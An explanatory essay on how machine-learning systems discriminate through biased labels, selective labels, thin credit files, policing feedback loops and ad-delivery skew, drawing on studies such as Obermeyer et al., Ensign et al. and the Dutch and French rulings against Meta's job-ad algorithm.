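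An employer could also do any of this on purpose and use the software to conceal it, a practice Barocas and Selbst call masking. They worry about masking less than about unintentional discrimination, because employment discrimination is already so hard to prove that a prejudiced employer would gain little from such an elaborate scheme.

Barocas and Selbst also distinguish models that are "not good enough" from those that are "too good". A model is not good enough if it underrates qualified people because the labels or the sample were bad, and current law can at least in theory deal with that. A model that uses commuting distance is too good, because distance does predict who will leave but also correlates with race. Barocas and Selbst see no obvious way to decide how strong such a correlation must be before an employer should give up a useful input.

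### When the data is right about the world

Franglen truthfully said that his rules came from earlier admissions. A developer today might defend a model the same way, by arguing that it only describes reality and that people who dislike the results should object to that reality, not the model. Whether this argument is good depends on what the labels record.

In the hiring example, the labels record prejudice. The model correctly predicts the managers' decisions but misjudges the applicants, since the Bs it rejects could do the job as well as the As it accepts. The defence that the model is accurate therefore fails by its own standard. The remedy is to correct the labels or replace them with something closer to what the employer wants, such as the results of a work test. The model would become less accurate only at imitating the old managers, and the employer would gain hundreds of good candidates.

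Other labels record a real difference that has an unjust cause. Suppose Duke Power had trained a model to predict who would pass a technical course, and examiners had marked the papers without knowing whose they were. Black workers who had been to segregated schools might well have failed more often. The records would be accurate, and changing the fails to passes would make the predictions wrong. It could also harm the workers by sending them on a course they were likely to fail without extra help.

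In a case like this, the remedy has to come from how people use the prediction. The company could ask whether the job requires the course, which is close to what the Supreme Court asked about the diploma. It could look for a different requirement that excludes fewer people. Or it could keep the model and offer extra teaching to people with low scores, so that the prediction helps those it would otherwise exclude. None of these steps would repair the schools, which no employer's model can do.

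Suresh and Guttag reserve the term "historical bias" for this second problem, where the world as it is conflicts with the values or objectives that people want a model to serve. Their example is an image search for "CEO". In 2018 women ran 5% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies, so results with 5% women would have been accurate. People's values determine whether such results are acceptable, and Google changed its results to include more women. Suresh and Guttag class prejudiced ratings of job candidates as a measurement problem, because the rating is a bad measure of suitability. Other researchers use "historical bias" more broadly. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, for example, refers to historical biases encoded in past decisions. The files at St George's fit this broader meaning. They accurately recorded what the panel had decided but were a poor guide to who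 would make a good doctor.

Lowry and Macpherson argue that rejecting people with foreign names is an inefficient way to find doctors who speak English badly, and that a better language test would do it properly. They accept that doctors need good English and that some overseas doctors lack it, and people sometimes use real differences like this to defend a prejudiced rule. That defence did not apply at St George's, because everyone who applied on that form would have had a good command of English.

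It can be hard to tell which kind of label the records contain. In the hiring example, the managers hired 400 As and 200 Bs because they were prejudiced. But suppose only 250 of the 1,000 Bs had been qualified, perhaps because Bs had gone to worse schools. Managers who treated everyone alike and hired 80% of the qualified people in each group would also have hired 400 As and 200 Bs. An employer that kept only the names and decisions can't distinguish the two cases. It would need separate evidence of who was qualified, such as grades from new assessors who review a sample of the old applications with the names removed.

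## How can accurate records still produce discrimination?

A model can disadvantage a group even when every entry in its training data is correct and nobody who made the records was prejudiced. The label may measure something other than what the organisation cares about. The records may leave out everyone the organisation turned away, or hold too little about some people to judge them well. The system's own decisions may also determine what is recorded next.

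Developers usually check a model by comparing its predictions with recorded outcomes that they kept out of the training data. A model with any of these four problems can pass this check.

### When the label measures the wrong thing

Many American hospitals run "high-risk care management" programmes, which provide dedicated nurses and extra appointments for patients with complicated illnesses. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who need them most. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one widely used product in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). They had access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores, the outcome it predicted and the patients' medical records, which is unusual for outside researchers.

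The main sample was 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified for the programme automatically. For those above the 55th, the software prompted their doctor to consider enrolling them.

The algorithm did not use race, but among patients with scores at the 97th percentile, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, with an average of 4.8 compared with 3.8. They also had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia.

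The gap came from the algorithm's label, which was the cost of each patient's care in the following year. The hospital treated the predicted cost as a measure of need. Sicker patients generally cost more, but Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty makes it harder to reach a clinic or take time off work, and that distrust of doctors and unequal treatment by them also play a part. The bills were accurate, but they recorded the care patients received, which was sometimes less than they needed.

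To estimate the effect on the programme, the researchers simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The simulation used how ill patients turned out to be, which no model can predict exactly, so a model used in practice would probably raise the share by less.

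The usual accuracy test would have found almost nothing wrong. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995, so the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) similarly argues that cost would have passed conventional validity tests as a reliable, well-measured label. Finding the problem requires comparing the scores with medical records separately for each group.

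Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three models in the same way but with different labels. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for in the following year.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
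| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Each model was best at predicting its own label and none was bad at predicting the others, but the choice of label nearly doubled the proportion of Black patients in the top group. A developer who compared the models only on how well they predicted cost would have picked the first.

Statisticians call this kind of problem *measurement error*, meaning that the label differs from what it is supposed to measure. Random errors that affect everyone alike mostly make a model less precise, but errors that affect one group more can make its predictions systematically wrong. In one experiment with chest X-rays, reported in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) relabelled a fifth of the women with disease in the training data as healthy, much as if doctors had missed their diagnoses, and left the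 test data unchanged. The resulting model detected disease in women less often than in men, and the gap between the two detection rates grew from 1 percentage point to 9. When they relabelled all the sick women, the gap reached 48 points. If the test data had contained the same missed diagnoses, much of this gap would not have shown up.

### What happened to the health-care algorithm

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients. The manufacturer and the researchers then kept the same inputs and training process but changed the label to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost, which cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. They tested this on stored records, so they did not measure how many more Black patients received extra care.

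Government Technology identifies the product as Impact Pro. New York's regulators told its maker, Optum, to stop using it or provide evidence against the study, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. Optum called the researchers' conclusion "misleading", saying that hospitals were supposed to combine the cost model with other information, especially the doctor's expertise, according to another report in the database.

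Obermeyer and colleagues had already tested that defence. Of the patients who joined the programme, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, so the doctors had corrected very little. Choosing those with the worst predicted health from the same groups would have made it 26.9%.

Other companies and researchers have since looked for the same fault. Milliman, which sells its own risk models, analysed them for racial bias using a sample of records from Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for older Americans. A 2025 study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases*, used a different statistical measure to compare Black and white patients whom a model classed as high-risk. The two groups differed significantly when the label was cost but not when it was chronic conditions. Among lower-risk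 patients, differences remained with either label.

Work on repairing existing systems still seems scarce. *Bias Mitigation in Primary Health Care Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review from January 2025, found only seven studies that had tried to reduce bias in existing primary-care models or datasets, including the change from cost to illness. *AI and the Reproduction of Health Inequity* (2026) argues that developers and hospitals should check what a label measures, and for whom, before they use the model. It also recommends that hospitals keep reporting who enrols, because some people selected by a fair score may not be reached or may not trust the offer. It is unclear how many hospitals have stopped using cost as a proxy for need.

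### Nobody learns whether refused applicants would have repaid

A bank that wants to predict repayment can use repayment itself as the label, but it will have that label only for people it lent to. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. It also affects employers, who never see how rejected applicants would have performed, and courts, which can't observe whether someone in prison would have reoffended if released.

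Suppose a bank has always required ten years of credit history. It receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, A and B, and 90% of each group would repay regardless of how long their credit history is. Group B includes many recent immigrants, so only 300 of its applicants meet the requirement, compared with 800 in group A.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 800 | 300 |
| Approved and repaid | 720 | 270 |
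| Refused | 200 | 700 |
| Refused but would have repaid | 180 | 630 |

The bank's files contain the first three rows and nothing from the fourth. They correctly show that 90% of borrowers in both groups repaid. If the bank trained and tested a model on these 1,100 loans, the test would reveal no problem with the ten-year rule, because nobody in the data has a shorter history. The 810 good borrowers whom the rule excluded never appear as errors, while bad loans appear as defaults. The bank therefore tends to learn when it has lent to someone who doesn't repay, but not when it has rejected someone who would have.

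Missing outcomes can also make a group look safer than it is. Suppose the bank made exceptions for 50 people with short histories because a branch manager knew them well, and all 50 repaid. A model trained on these cases might rate short histories as safe, because its inputs don't include the manager's knowledge. A developer can't tell from the data alone whether the model rates a group too high or too low, but can find which kinds of applicant have few or no outcomes by counting refusals as well as loans.

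*How Costly is Noise?* (Blattner and Nelson, 2021) examines how people whom American mortgage lenders had refused later handled other debts. Anonymised credit reports for 50 million consumers, covering 2009 to 2017, showed whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on a credit card, car loan or home-equity loan. More than 90% of applicants had some other loan or card. Refused applicants did default more often on average, which suggests that the lenders' decisions contained real information. But a person may pay the mortgage and miss a card payment, so these defaults are only a substitute for knowing whether refused applicants would have repaid a mortgage.

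The other method used the timing of bank examinations. US regulators check whether banks serve their local communities, and banks tend to lend more freely just before an examination. Some applicants who would normally be narrowly rejected therefore get mortgages, and their repayments show how risky such applicants are. This works only for people near the cut-off, so it gives little information about those a bank would refuse at any time.

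### Why a thin file can lower someone's chances

Even correct labels for every applicant would not help much if the inputs contained little information about some of them. A credit score is based on a person's past borrowing. Someone with one credit card has a "thin" file, from which a lender can learn less than from a file with a dozen accounts.

Blattner and Nelson measured this with the *AUC*, the probability that a credit score ranks a randomly chosen borrower who did not default above a randomly chosen one who did. The AUC is 0.5 for a coin toss and 1 for a perfect score. A commonly used American credit score had an AUC of 0.72 for people with one or two accounts and 0.85 for those with 10 to 14. Minority applicants were about twice as likely as others to have only one or two. Overall, the AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants and 9% lower for those on low incomes.

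A less precise score need not be too low on average, but it can still reduce approvals, because a sensible lender gives it less weight. Suppose a lender's best estimate of an applicant's reliability is

*estimate = w × score + (1 − w) × average*

where the average is that of all similar applicants. The weight *w* is V / (V + N), where V is the variance in people's true reliability and N is the variance of the error in the score. The larger the error, the closer the estimate moves to the average. Blattner and Nelson's model of lending uses a more general version of this formula.

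Say reliability averages 50, with a standard deviation of 10, among both thick-file and thin-file applicants. The error has a standard deviation of 5 for thick files and 10 for thin ones. The weights are then 100 / 125 = 0.8 and 100 / 200 = 0.5. Two people who both score 60 get different estimates:

- thick file: 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 = 58
- thin file: 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 50 = 55

If the lender requires an estimate of 56, it approves the first person and refuses the second. It approves about 25% of all thick-file applicants and 20% of thin-file applicants, although the two groups are equally reliable. If thin files are more common in one ethnic group, that group will get fewer loans, even if the lender doesn't know anyone's race.

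This depends on the cut-off being above the average. With a cut-off of 44, the lender would approve about 75% of the thick files and 80% of the thin ones, because thin files pull weak applicants' scores up towards the average. Noise can therefore raise a group's approval rate where lenders accept most people. Even then, the lender refuses more of the group's good borrowers and accepts more of its bad ones than it would if their files were fuller.

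Blattner and Nelson estimate that making credit scores equally precise for all groups would reduce the gaps in US mortgage approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would go to people whom lenders should already have accepted on financial grounds. These estimates come from a model of how lenders behave, since nobody has tested this change in an experiment.

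A single accuracy figure can hide all this, because most of the people in the test have thicker files. Checking each group's average may not reveal it either, since thin-file applicants with an estimate of 55 in the example above do have an average reliability of 55. To find the difference, someone has to measure how well the score separates good borrowers from bad ones within each group.

Collecting data on more people from the disadvantaged group may not solve the problem. Blattner and Nelson tested something close to this by building their own models from up to 219 facts about each applicant. They gave minority applicants more weight in training, then tried a separate model for each group. Neither change made much difference. Differences in what the applicants' files contained, such as few accounts or past defaults, explained about half of the gap in precision.

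Ceccon and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. They removed some or all of the disadvantaged group from the training data in seven datasets. In most cases, the model did about as well for that group as before, even when its training data contained none of them. The clearest exception was a model that predicted who earns over $50,000. When it was trained without women, the gap between how often it recognised high-earning men and high-earning women rose from 8 percentage points to 21. Mislabelling only a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much.

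When the labels were biased in this way, the group fared better on average in six of the eight comparisons if it was left out of the data, though the differences were often small and uncertain. The experiments used standard research datasets, and a group whose outcomes depend on different inputs could still be badly harmed by being left out. But together the two studies suggest that developers should worry more about how well the data describes the people in a group than about how many of them it includes.

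Thin files can also perpetuate themselves, because someone who can't get a loan can't build up a record of repaying one.

### How police patrols create the records that send them back

A *feedback loop* occurs when a system's outputs shape the data it is later trained on. Predictive policing is the standard example. Software uses past crime records to choose where officers patrol, the officers find crimes there, and those crimes become new records. Crimes they would have found elsewhere go unrecorded unless somebody reports them. *FairSense* (2025), which simulates the long-term effects of such systems, notes that a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate prediction can start the loop.

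Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explain it with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, which we can call North and South. The urn contains a red ball for every recorded crime in North and a black ball for every one in South. Each day has three steps:

1. Draw a ball at random and send the officer to the district it stands for.
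2. Put the ball back.
3. If the officer finds a crime, add another ball of the same colour.

The officer is scrupulously fair and finds crime at the true rate wherever she goes. To keep the numbers simple, suppose that both districts have the same amount of crime, that she finds exactly one crime on every visit, and that each district starts with one record. Here is one way the first six days could go:

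| Day | Chance of going to North | Officer goes to | Records afterwards (North–South) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | North | 2–1 |
| 2 | 67% | North | 3–1 |
| 3 | 75% | North | 4–1 |
| 4 | 80% | South | 4–2 |
| 5 | 67% | North | 5–2 |
| 6 | 71% | North | 6–2 |

North now has three times as many recorded crimes as South, and the officer has a 75% chance of going there on day 7. Splits this uneven are common. After 98 days there will be 100 records, and every split from 1–99 to 99–1 is equally likely. So in about half of all runs, one district will have at least three quarters of the records.

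The split does not even out later, because each new ball changes the proportions less than the one before. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem to show that the long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a *beta distribution*, with the starting numbers of records as its two parameters. If each district starts with one record, any share is equally likely. If North starts with 60 records and South with 40, perhaps because police used to patrol North more, North's share will usually end up within about five percentage points of 60%. The system will preserve the old imbalance indefinitely, even though the districts are the same.

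If crime rates differ even slightly between two districts, the theory predicts that the one with the higher rate will eventually get all the patrols. But if patrols have a 10% chance of finding a crime in one district and 11% in the other, and each district starts with 100 records, the basic urn model would typically need trillions of records before the second district got even 90% of the patrols. The shift is faster if the difference is larger or if the system discards old records, as many real systems do.

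Ensign and colleagues ran a more realistic test with data from Oakland, California, that Lum and Isaac had assembled for a study of drug policing. They compared the two districts with the most recorded drug crime. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 56.7% of patrols to the one with more recorded crime. When the urn model used only crimes that officers discovered, and old records gradually dropped out, it eventually assigned every patrol to that district. Adding crimes that residents reported reduced the error but did not remove it.

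The usual accuracy tests would not expose the loop. If North gets 75% of the patrols, the model predicts that 75% of the next records will come from North, and they will. Dividing the crimes found by the number of visits in the patrol logs would expose it, because the result is one crime per visit in both districts. A developer who has only the crime records can't do this calculation.

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction based on the same idea. If 90% of patrols go to North, the police should leave out 90% of the crimes they discover there before retraining the model, and only 10% of those they discover in South. If the two districts have equal crime, they then contribute equally to the retraining data. In the Oakland simulations, this brought patrols close to the right proportions. The correction assumes that residents' reports match the true crime rate, which they often don't. *A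 Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá by Akpinar and colleagues, in which districts where victims reported fewer crimes got fewer predicted hot spots, regardless of how much crime they had.

Evidence from police forces that used these systems is less clear. PredPol, a commercial program, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods, according to a 2021 investigation that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* cites. A feedback loop, biased starting records or real differences in crime could each explain that finding. A randomised trial of a similar model, which Semsar and colleagues also discuss, found no significant racial difference in arrests between days when an algorithm chose the patrol areas and days when human analysts did. But the analysts may have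 had the same biases as the algorithm, and the trial did not examine whether patrols became more concentrated over time.

Semsar and colleagues tested the feedback loop on crime records from Baltimore, whose police began using predictive software around 2018. They simulated 300 days of patrols in eight settings, which varied conditions such as the number of officers (40 or 400), and ran each simulation 20 times. They compared PredPol's method with ordinary hot-spot policing, which maps where past crimes were densest. Patrols became more concentrated under both methods, so returning to the older one would not necessarily solve the problem. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings and had the smallest racial gap in patrols in five. However, the researchers warn that its bias grew faster, so it might do worse over a longer period.

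The direction of the bias was less predictable than Ensign and colleagues' Oakland results might suggest. In some Baltimore simulations, white neighbourhoods received more than their share of police. However, the simulations treat the city's recorded crimes as the crimes that actually occurred. If Baltimore's police had overlooked crime in some neighbourhoods for years, those crimes would be missing from both the data used to plan patrols and the data used to judge them.

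## How do recommendation and advertising systems discriminate?

Recommendation and advertising systems learn mostly from what their users do, such as which adverts they click, which profiles they like and which messages they answer. These records can carry stereotypes even if nobody at the company has ever judged anyone. If women have rarely clicked on job adverts for mechanics, the software will tend to show the next one to men.

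### Learning from clicks

Each time a site shows somebody an item, it can store facts about the person, facts about the item, and whether the person clicked, which serves as the label. A model trained on millions of these records estimates how likely a person is to click on an item, and the site shows each person the items with the highest estimates. A dating app can do the same with likes, and a rental site with replies.

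A new advert has no clicks yet, so the model has to rely on how people reacted to similar ones. An advert with a picture of a lorry will probably go to people like those who clicked on earlier adverts with lorries. Hiding users' sex from the model would not prevent it from showing the advert mostly to one sex, because the pages users follow and the adverts they have clicked are proxies for sex.

Small differences in behaviour can become large differences in what people see. Suppose 2% of men and 1% of women click on adverts for mechanics, and the model knows only each user's sex. If the site shows the advert to the 10,000 people it predicts are most likely to click, all of them will be men.

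### How an advert for everyone can reach mostly men

When Facebook has space for an advert, it runs an automatic auction among the advertisers who want to reach that user. The highest bid does not always win. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula that Meta, Facebook's owner, uses to compare adverts:

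*total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score*

The estimated action rate is the predicted probability that the user will take the action the advertiser wants, such as clicking on the ad. Advertisers generally set a budget and let Meta bid for them, so Meta's software controls all three numbers.

Suppose a garage wants to hire a mechanic and asks Facebook to show its advert to every adult nearby. The garage bids £2 per click, Facebook predicts click rates of 2% for men and 1% for women, and the quality score adds 1p. The advert is worth 5p when the user is a man (£2 × 0.02 + 1p) and 3p when the user is a woman. If the best rival advert is equally likely to be worth anything from 2p to 6p, the garage wins 75% of the auctions for men and 25% of those for women. With equal numbers of men and women online, three quarters of the people who see the advert are men.

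Other advertisers can create a gap even when both sexes are equally likely to click. Suppose shops pay extra to reach women, so that the best rival advert for a woman is worth between 3p and 7p. An advert worth 5p for everyone would still win 75% of auctions for men but only 50% for women, so 60% of its audience would be male. Against these rivals, the garage's advert, which women are less likely to click, would never reach a woman.

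Lambrecht and Tucker (2018), in *Algorithmic Bias?*, describe an advert for careers in science and technology that was meant to be gender-neutral. Fewer women than men saw it because younger women are a prized audience, which makes them more expensive to reach.

### Tests of Facebook's job adverts

Early complaints about Facebook concerned *targeting*, the advertiser's own choice of audience. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica bought housing adverts that excluded users with certain "ethnic affinities". Much less was known about *delivery*, Facebook's choice of who sees an advert within that audience. When the US housing department sued over both, Facebook replied that there was "no evidence" that its delivery system contributed to discrimination.

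In *Discrimination through optimization*, Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) spent over $8,500 on hundreds of adverts and compared the audiences of adverts with identical targeting. In the most extreme cases, their adverts for lumber jobs reached an audience that was 90% male and 72% white, those for supermarket cashiers reached an audience that was 85% female, and those for taxi companies reached an audience that was 75% Black. The audiences of their housing adverts ranged from about 51% to 72% Black.

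The audience for the same advert also changed with its budget, from over 55% men when the budget was very low to under 45% when it was high. This fits the idea that women's attention costs more.

Another experiment tested whether the skew came from users' reactions. The researchers took pictures that stereotypically interest men or women and made them more than 98% transparent, so people saw only a white square but software could still read the image. Facebook delivered the two sets of pictures to significantly different audiences. Users could not have reacted to pictures they couldn't see, so Facebook's software had apparently classified the images and predicted who would be interested.

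AlgorithmWatch's *Automated discrimination* describes a similar test in five European countries that targeted adverts only by area. In Germany, an advert for truck drivers reached 4,864 men and 386 women, while one for childcare workers that ran at the same time reached 258 men and 6,456 women. AlgorithmWatch also ran the adverts on Google, where the gaps were smaller and followed no consistent pattern. In Germany, the truck-driver advert was the one Google showed most to women. But AlgorithmWatch had to set its bids differently on Google, so the two platforms are hard to compare.

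The campaign organisation Global Witness ran real job adverts on Facebook in Britain in 2021, then repeated the test in other countries. It posted nine gender-neutral adverts for the Dutch test and asked Facebook to show them to adults in the Netherlands, according to the Curaçao Chronicle. Global Witness' *New evidence of Facebook's sexist algorithm* (2023) explains that it had to choose each campaign's goal from Facebook's list, and its choice sent the adverts to the users Facebook thought most likely to click. The Dutch and French figures below come from the organisation's press release, which Ekklesia republished.

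| Country | Mostly men saw | Mostly women saw |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Lumber worker (90%) | Supermarket cashier (85%) |
| Germany | Truck driver (93%) | Childcare worker (96%) |
| Britain | Mechanic (96%) | Nursery nurse (95%) |
| Netherlands | Chef (79%) | Receptionist (97%) |
| France | Pilot (about 75%) | Psychologist (88%) |

These results are for individual adverts, so they don't show how skewed Facebook's job adverts are on average. But neither the price of showing adverts to women nor the share of women among Facebook's users can explain them. Either would skew every advert in a country in the same direction, whereas these adverts skewed towards women for some jobs and towards men for others.

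### The Dutch and French rulings

In June 2023, Global Witness and Bureau Clara Wichmann, a Dutch women's rights organisation, complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the country's equality body. On 18 February 2025, the Institute ruled that Meta's Irish subsidiary, which manages Facebook's adverts in Europe, had indirectly discriminated on grounds of gender.

According to Prakken d'Oliveira, the law firm that represented the two organisations, the Institute reasoned that offering job adverts on Facebook is a service, so equal treatment law applies to it. The tests created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta failed to refute. The Institute also held that Meta must investigate how much its algorithm stereotypes people and counteract that stereotyping, and that Meta had not shown that it did so.

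The presumption matters because a woman who never sees a vacancy can hardly prove that an algorithm hid it from her. Here, outsiders with no access to Meta's data bought a few adverts, and this was enough to make Meta explain itself. Global Witness had also found differences between age groups, but the Institute did not find age discrimination.

Meta usually responds publicly that it does not let advertisers target job adverts by gender. *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules* (Dotto, 2025) reports that the company says this restriction applies in the United States, Canada and more than 40 European countries and territories. This response misses the point, because Global Witness had not targeted anyone by gender. MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model* reports that, in the proceedings,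 Meta acknowledged that gender data can be part of the algorithm but did not refute the claim that this could promote stereotypes.

Reuters' *Meta rejects French rights watchdog's ruling against algorithm* (2025) reports that France's equality body, the Défenseur des droits, reached a similar conclusion on 10 October 2025. According to HCAMag's *Regulator rules that Facebook's job ads algorithm is discriminatory*, the body found that Facebook's system treats people "differently because of their gender" and classed this as indirect discrimination, although British law would normally class such treatment as direct discrimination.

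The French body recommended that Meta make its job adverts non-discriminatory and gave it three months to report what it had done. "We disagree with this decision and are assessing our options," a Meta spokesperson said, according to NDTV.

Neither decision seems to have forced Meta to change anything. The French measures were recommendations, and the Dutch Institute's rulings are advisory. In an October 2026 interview with Turkey's state news agency, Anadolu Ajansı (*Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*), Berty Bannor of Bureau Clara Wichmann called the Dutch ruling a precedent because an equality body had confirmed for the first time that a big technology company has such a duty of care. Bannor did not mention any change to the algorithm since the ruling. According to the agency, Meta maintained throughout the proceedings that the Netherlands had no jurisdiction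 over it.

### The American housing settlement

In the United States, Meta settled a case with the Justice Department in 2022 and agreed to change its delivery system, but only for housing adverts. It built what it calls the Variance Reduction System. Imana and colleagues explain how this works.

The system first works out whom an advert would reach if delivery were neutral. It takes everyone who fits the advertiser's targeting and adds up all the adverts of any kind that Facebook showed them in the past 30 days. If half of those showings, or *impressions*, went to women, then women should get about half of the impressions of the housing advert. The system then compares this with the actual delivery. If 60% of the impressions go to women and 40% to men, the gap is

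*½ × (|0.5 − 0.4| + |0.5 − 0.6|) = 0.1*

so 10% of the impressions would have to move from women to men. The settlement calls this figure the "variance", although it is not what statisticians mean by the word. When the gap is too large, the system raises or lowers the advertiser's bids for particular users to bring delivery closer to the target. It uses the sex that users report and estimates their race from their surname and postcode.

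The settlement required the gap to be no more than 10% for most housing adverts with at least 1,000 impressions. The required share was 91.7% of these adverts when the gap was measured by sex and 81% when it was measured by race.

Imana and colleagues tested the system from outside by running the same advert twice, once labelled as a housing advert, which switches the correction on, and once without the label. They used adverts for other things, such as a hair product and golf, because advertisers must label real housing adverts. They ran 36 pairs, 18 to measure the racial gap and 18 to measure the gender gap. Without the correction, the racial gap was above 10% in all 18 pairs. With it, the gap was below 10% in every pair and below 5% in 15. The gender gaps were mostly small even without the correction.

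On average, the corrected adverts reached 9.8% fewer people, and reaching each person cost 12% more. In four of six comparisons with the hair product, both groups saw less of the advert, so the system narrowed the gap partly by reducing exposure for everyone. These losses seem avoidable. When the researchers split the advertiser's budget instead, the adverts reached more people in every group than with Meta's system, at a lower cost.

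The target has two weaknesses. It counts impressions rather than people, so an advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times would meet it perfectly. It also counts every advert equally, however many impressions it gets. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all impressions, so a company could in theory meet the racial target while leaving most impressions uncorrected. Imana and colleagues don't show that Meta has done this.

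Meta voluntarily extended the system to job and credit adverts, but the correction appears to be much weaker there. When the hair advert had no label, 60–65% of the people who saw it were Black. The share was 43–44% with a housing label and 55–60% with an employment or credit label. This part of the test used only one advert, though results were similar across three different audiences.

### Breeze, the dating app that reported itself

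Breeze is a Dutch dating app with about 30,000 active users a month. It shows each user a handful of profiles a day, and when two people like each other, they arrange a date without chatting first. Users who dislike the suggestions can't keep scrolling for better ones, as they could on many other apps, so the matching algorithm largely determines whom they might meet.

de Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2025), in *Digital Discrimination in Dating Apps and the Dutch Breeze case*, describe how the company came to suspect its own software. Some users had complained in a survey that their suggestions weren't ethnically diverse enough. Breeze then checked the app and concluded that it was probably showing dark-skinned users less often than light-skinned ones. The algorithm did not know anyone's ethnicity and couldn't see their photos. It learned from profile texts and from whom people liked. Most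 users were light-skinned, and Breeze believed that many people prefer to date within their own ethnic group. Dark-skinned users would then get fewer likes, and the algorithm favoured profiles that were likely to get a match.

A related problem is *popularity bias*, where a recommender shows popular items even more often than their popularity justifies. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think it plausible that Breeze had this problem too. If so, dark-skinned users would have lost more views than other users' preferences could explain.

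Breeze asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether it could adjust the algorithm, and whether doing so would count as favouring dark-skinned users. In September 2023, the Institute replied that Breeze was required to remove the disadvantage. Dutch law permits positive discrimination only under strict conditions, but the Institute did not regard the change as positive discrimination because it would make dark-skinned users' position more equal without privileging them.

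According to the Institute, users may prefer people of a certain ethnicity when they choose a date, but Breeze is in a different position because it offers a service. If that service works sufficiently worse for dark-skinned people, they have less access to it.

The ruling is limited evidence of what the algorithm did, because the Institute accepted Breeze's account without any statistical test. The Institute also did not decide whether the discrimination was illegal, and Breeze had not tried to justify it. De Jonge and Zuiderveen Borgesius think a court might have accepted a justification if Breeze could show that it had looked for a less harmful way of matching people.

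### Almost equal scores, very unequal attention

Breeze's users either saw a profile or didn't. In a ranked list everyone appears, but the people at the top get more *exposure*, the attention they receive because of where the system places them.

Suppose a job site ranks ten candidates for a recruiter. Their scores are nearly identical, falling from 0.800 to 0.791 in steps of 0.001. Group A holds ranks one to five, and group B holds ranks six to ten. Researchers often assume that attention falls as 1/log₂(rank + 1), so the third candidate gets half as much attention as the first.

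| Group A | Attention | Group B | Attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 1 | 1.00 | Rank 6 | 0.36 |
| Rank 2 | 0.63 | Rank 7 | 0.33 |
| Rank 3 | 0.50 | Rank 8 | 0.32 |
| Rank 4 | 0.43 | Rank 9 | 0.30 |
| Rank 5 | 0.39 | Rank 10 | 0.29 |
| Total | 2.95 | Total | 1.60 |

Group B gets about 54% of group A's exposure, although its average score is only 0.6% lower. Comparing the two groups' scores would therefore reveal almost nothing wrong. The formula is only a rough guide to how people read, and the real gap may be larger. For example, if the recruiter stops after five names, group B gets no exposure.

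Alternating the groups in a ranking helps, but if A always goes first, B still gets only about 80% of A's exposure. For equal exposure, the groups would have to take turns at the top from one search to the next. Otherwise a feedback loop may form, in which the system counts the clicks candidates get for being at the top as evidence that they belong there.

### Do these systems only give people what they want?

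When Global Witness published its British results, Facebook replied that its system is meant to "serve people ads they will be most interested in". This is a reasonable aim, since men and women differ on average in which jobs they look for, and few people want a feed full of vacancies they would never consider. Even AlgorithmWatch did not expect its adverts to reach equal numbers of men and women.

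However, users' preferences don't explain all of the skew. In Lambrecht and Tucker's study, some women missed the science careers advert because other advertisers were paying more to reach them. On Breeze, some users said they wanted more diverse suggestions than they were getting.

A prediction about a group can also disadvantage members who don't fit it. In the garage example, suppose there is one auction for each of 100,000 men and 100,000 women. If everyone saw the advert, 2,000 men and 1,000 women would click, so women make up a third of the interested people. But the advert reaches 75% of the men and 25% of the women, including 1,500 of the interested men and 250 of the interested women. Women are therefore a seventh of the interested people who see it. A woman who wants to be a mechanic is a third as likely to see the advert as a man who wants the same.

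Better information about individuals would help, for example if the software had a record of a woman reading about engines every evening. But it would have no such record for a woman who has only just started to think about changing careers.

If the garage's advert were shown to equal numbers of men and women, with the same 100,000 showings, it would reach 500 interested women instead of 250, and 1,000 interested men instead of 1,500. The garage would get 14% fewer clicks. That loss would be hard to justify for a shoe advert, but it seems fairly small for a job advert if it gives women the same chance as men to find out about the vacancy.

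## Do language models treat people differently by identity?

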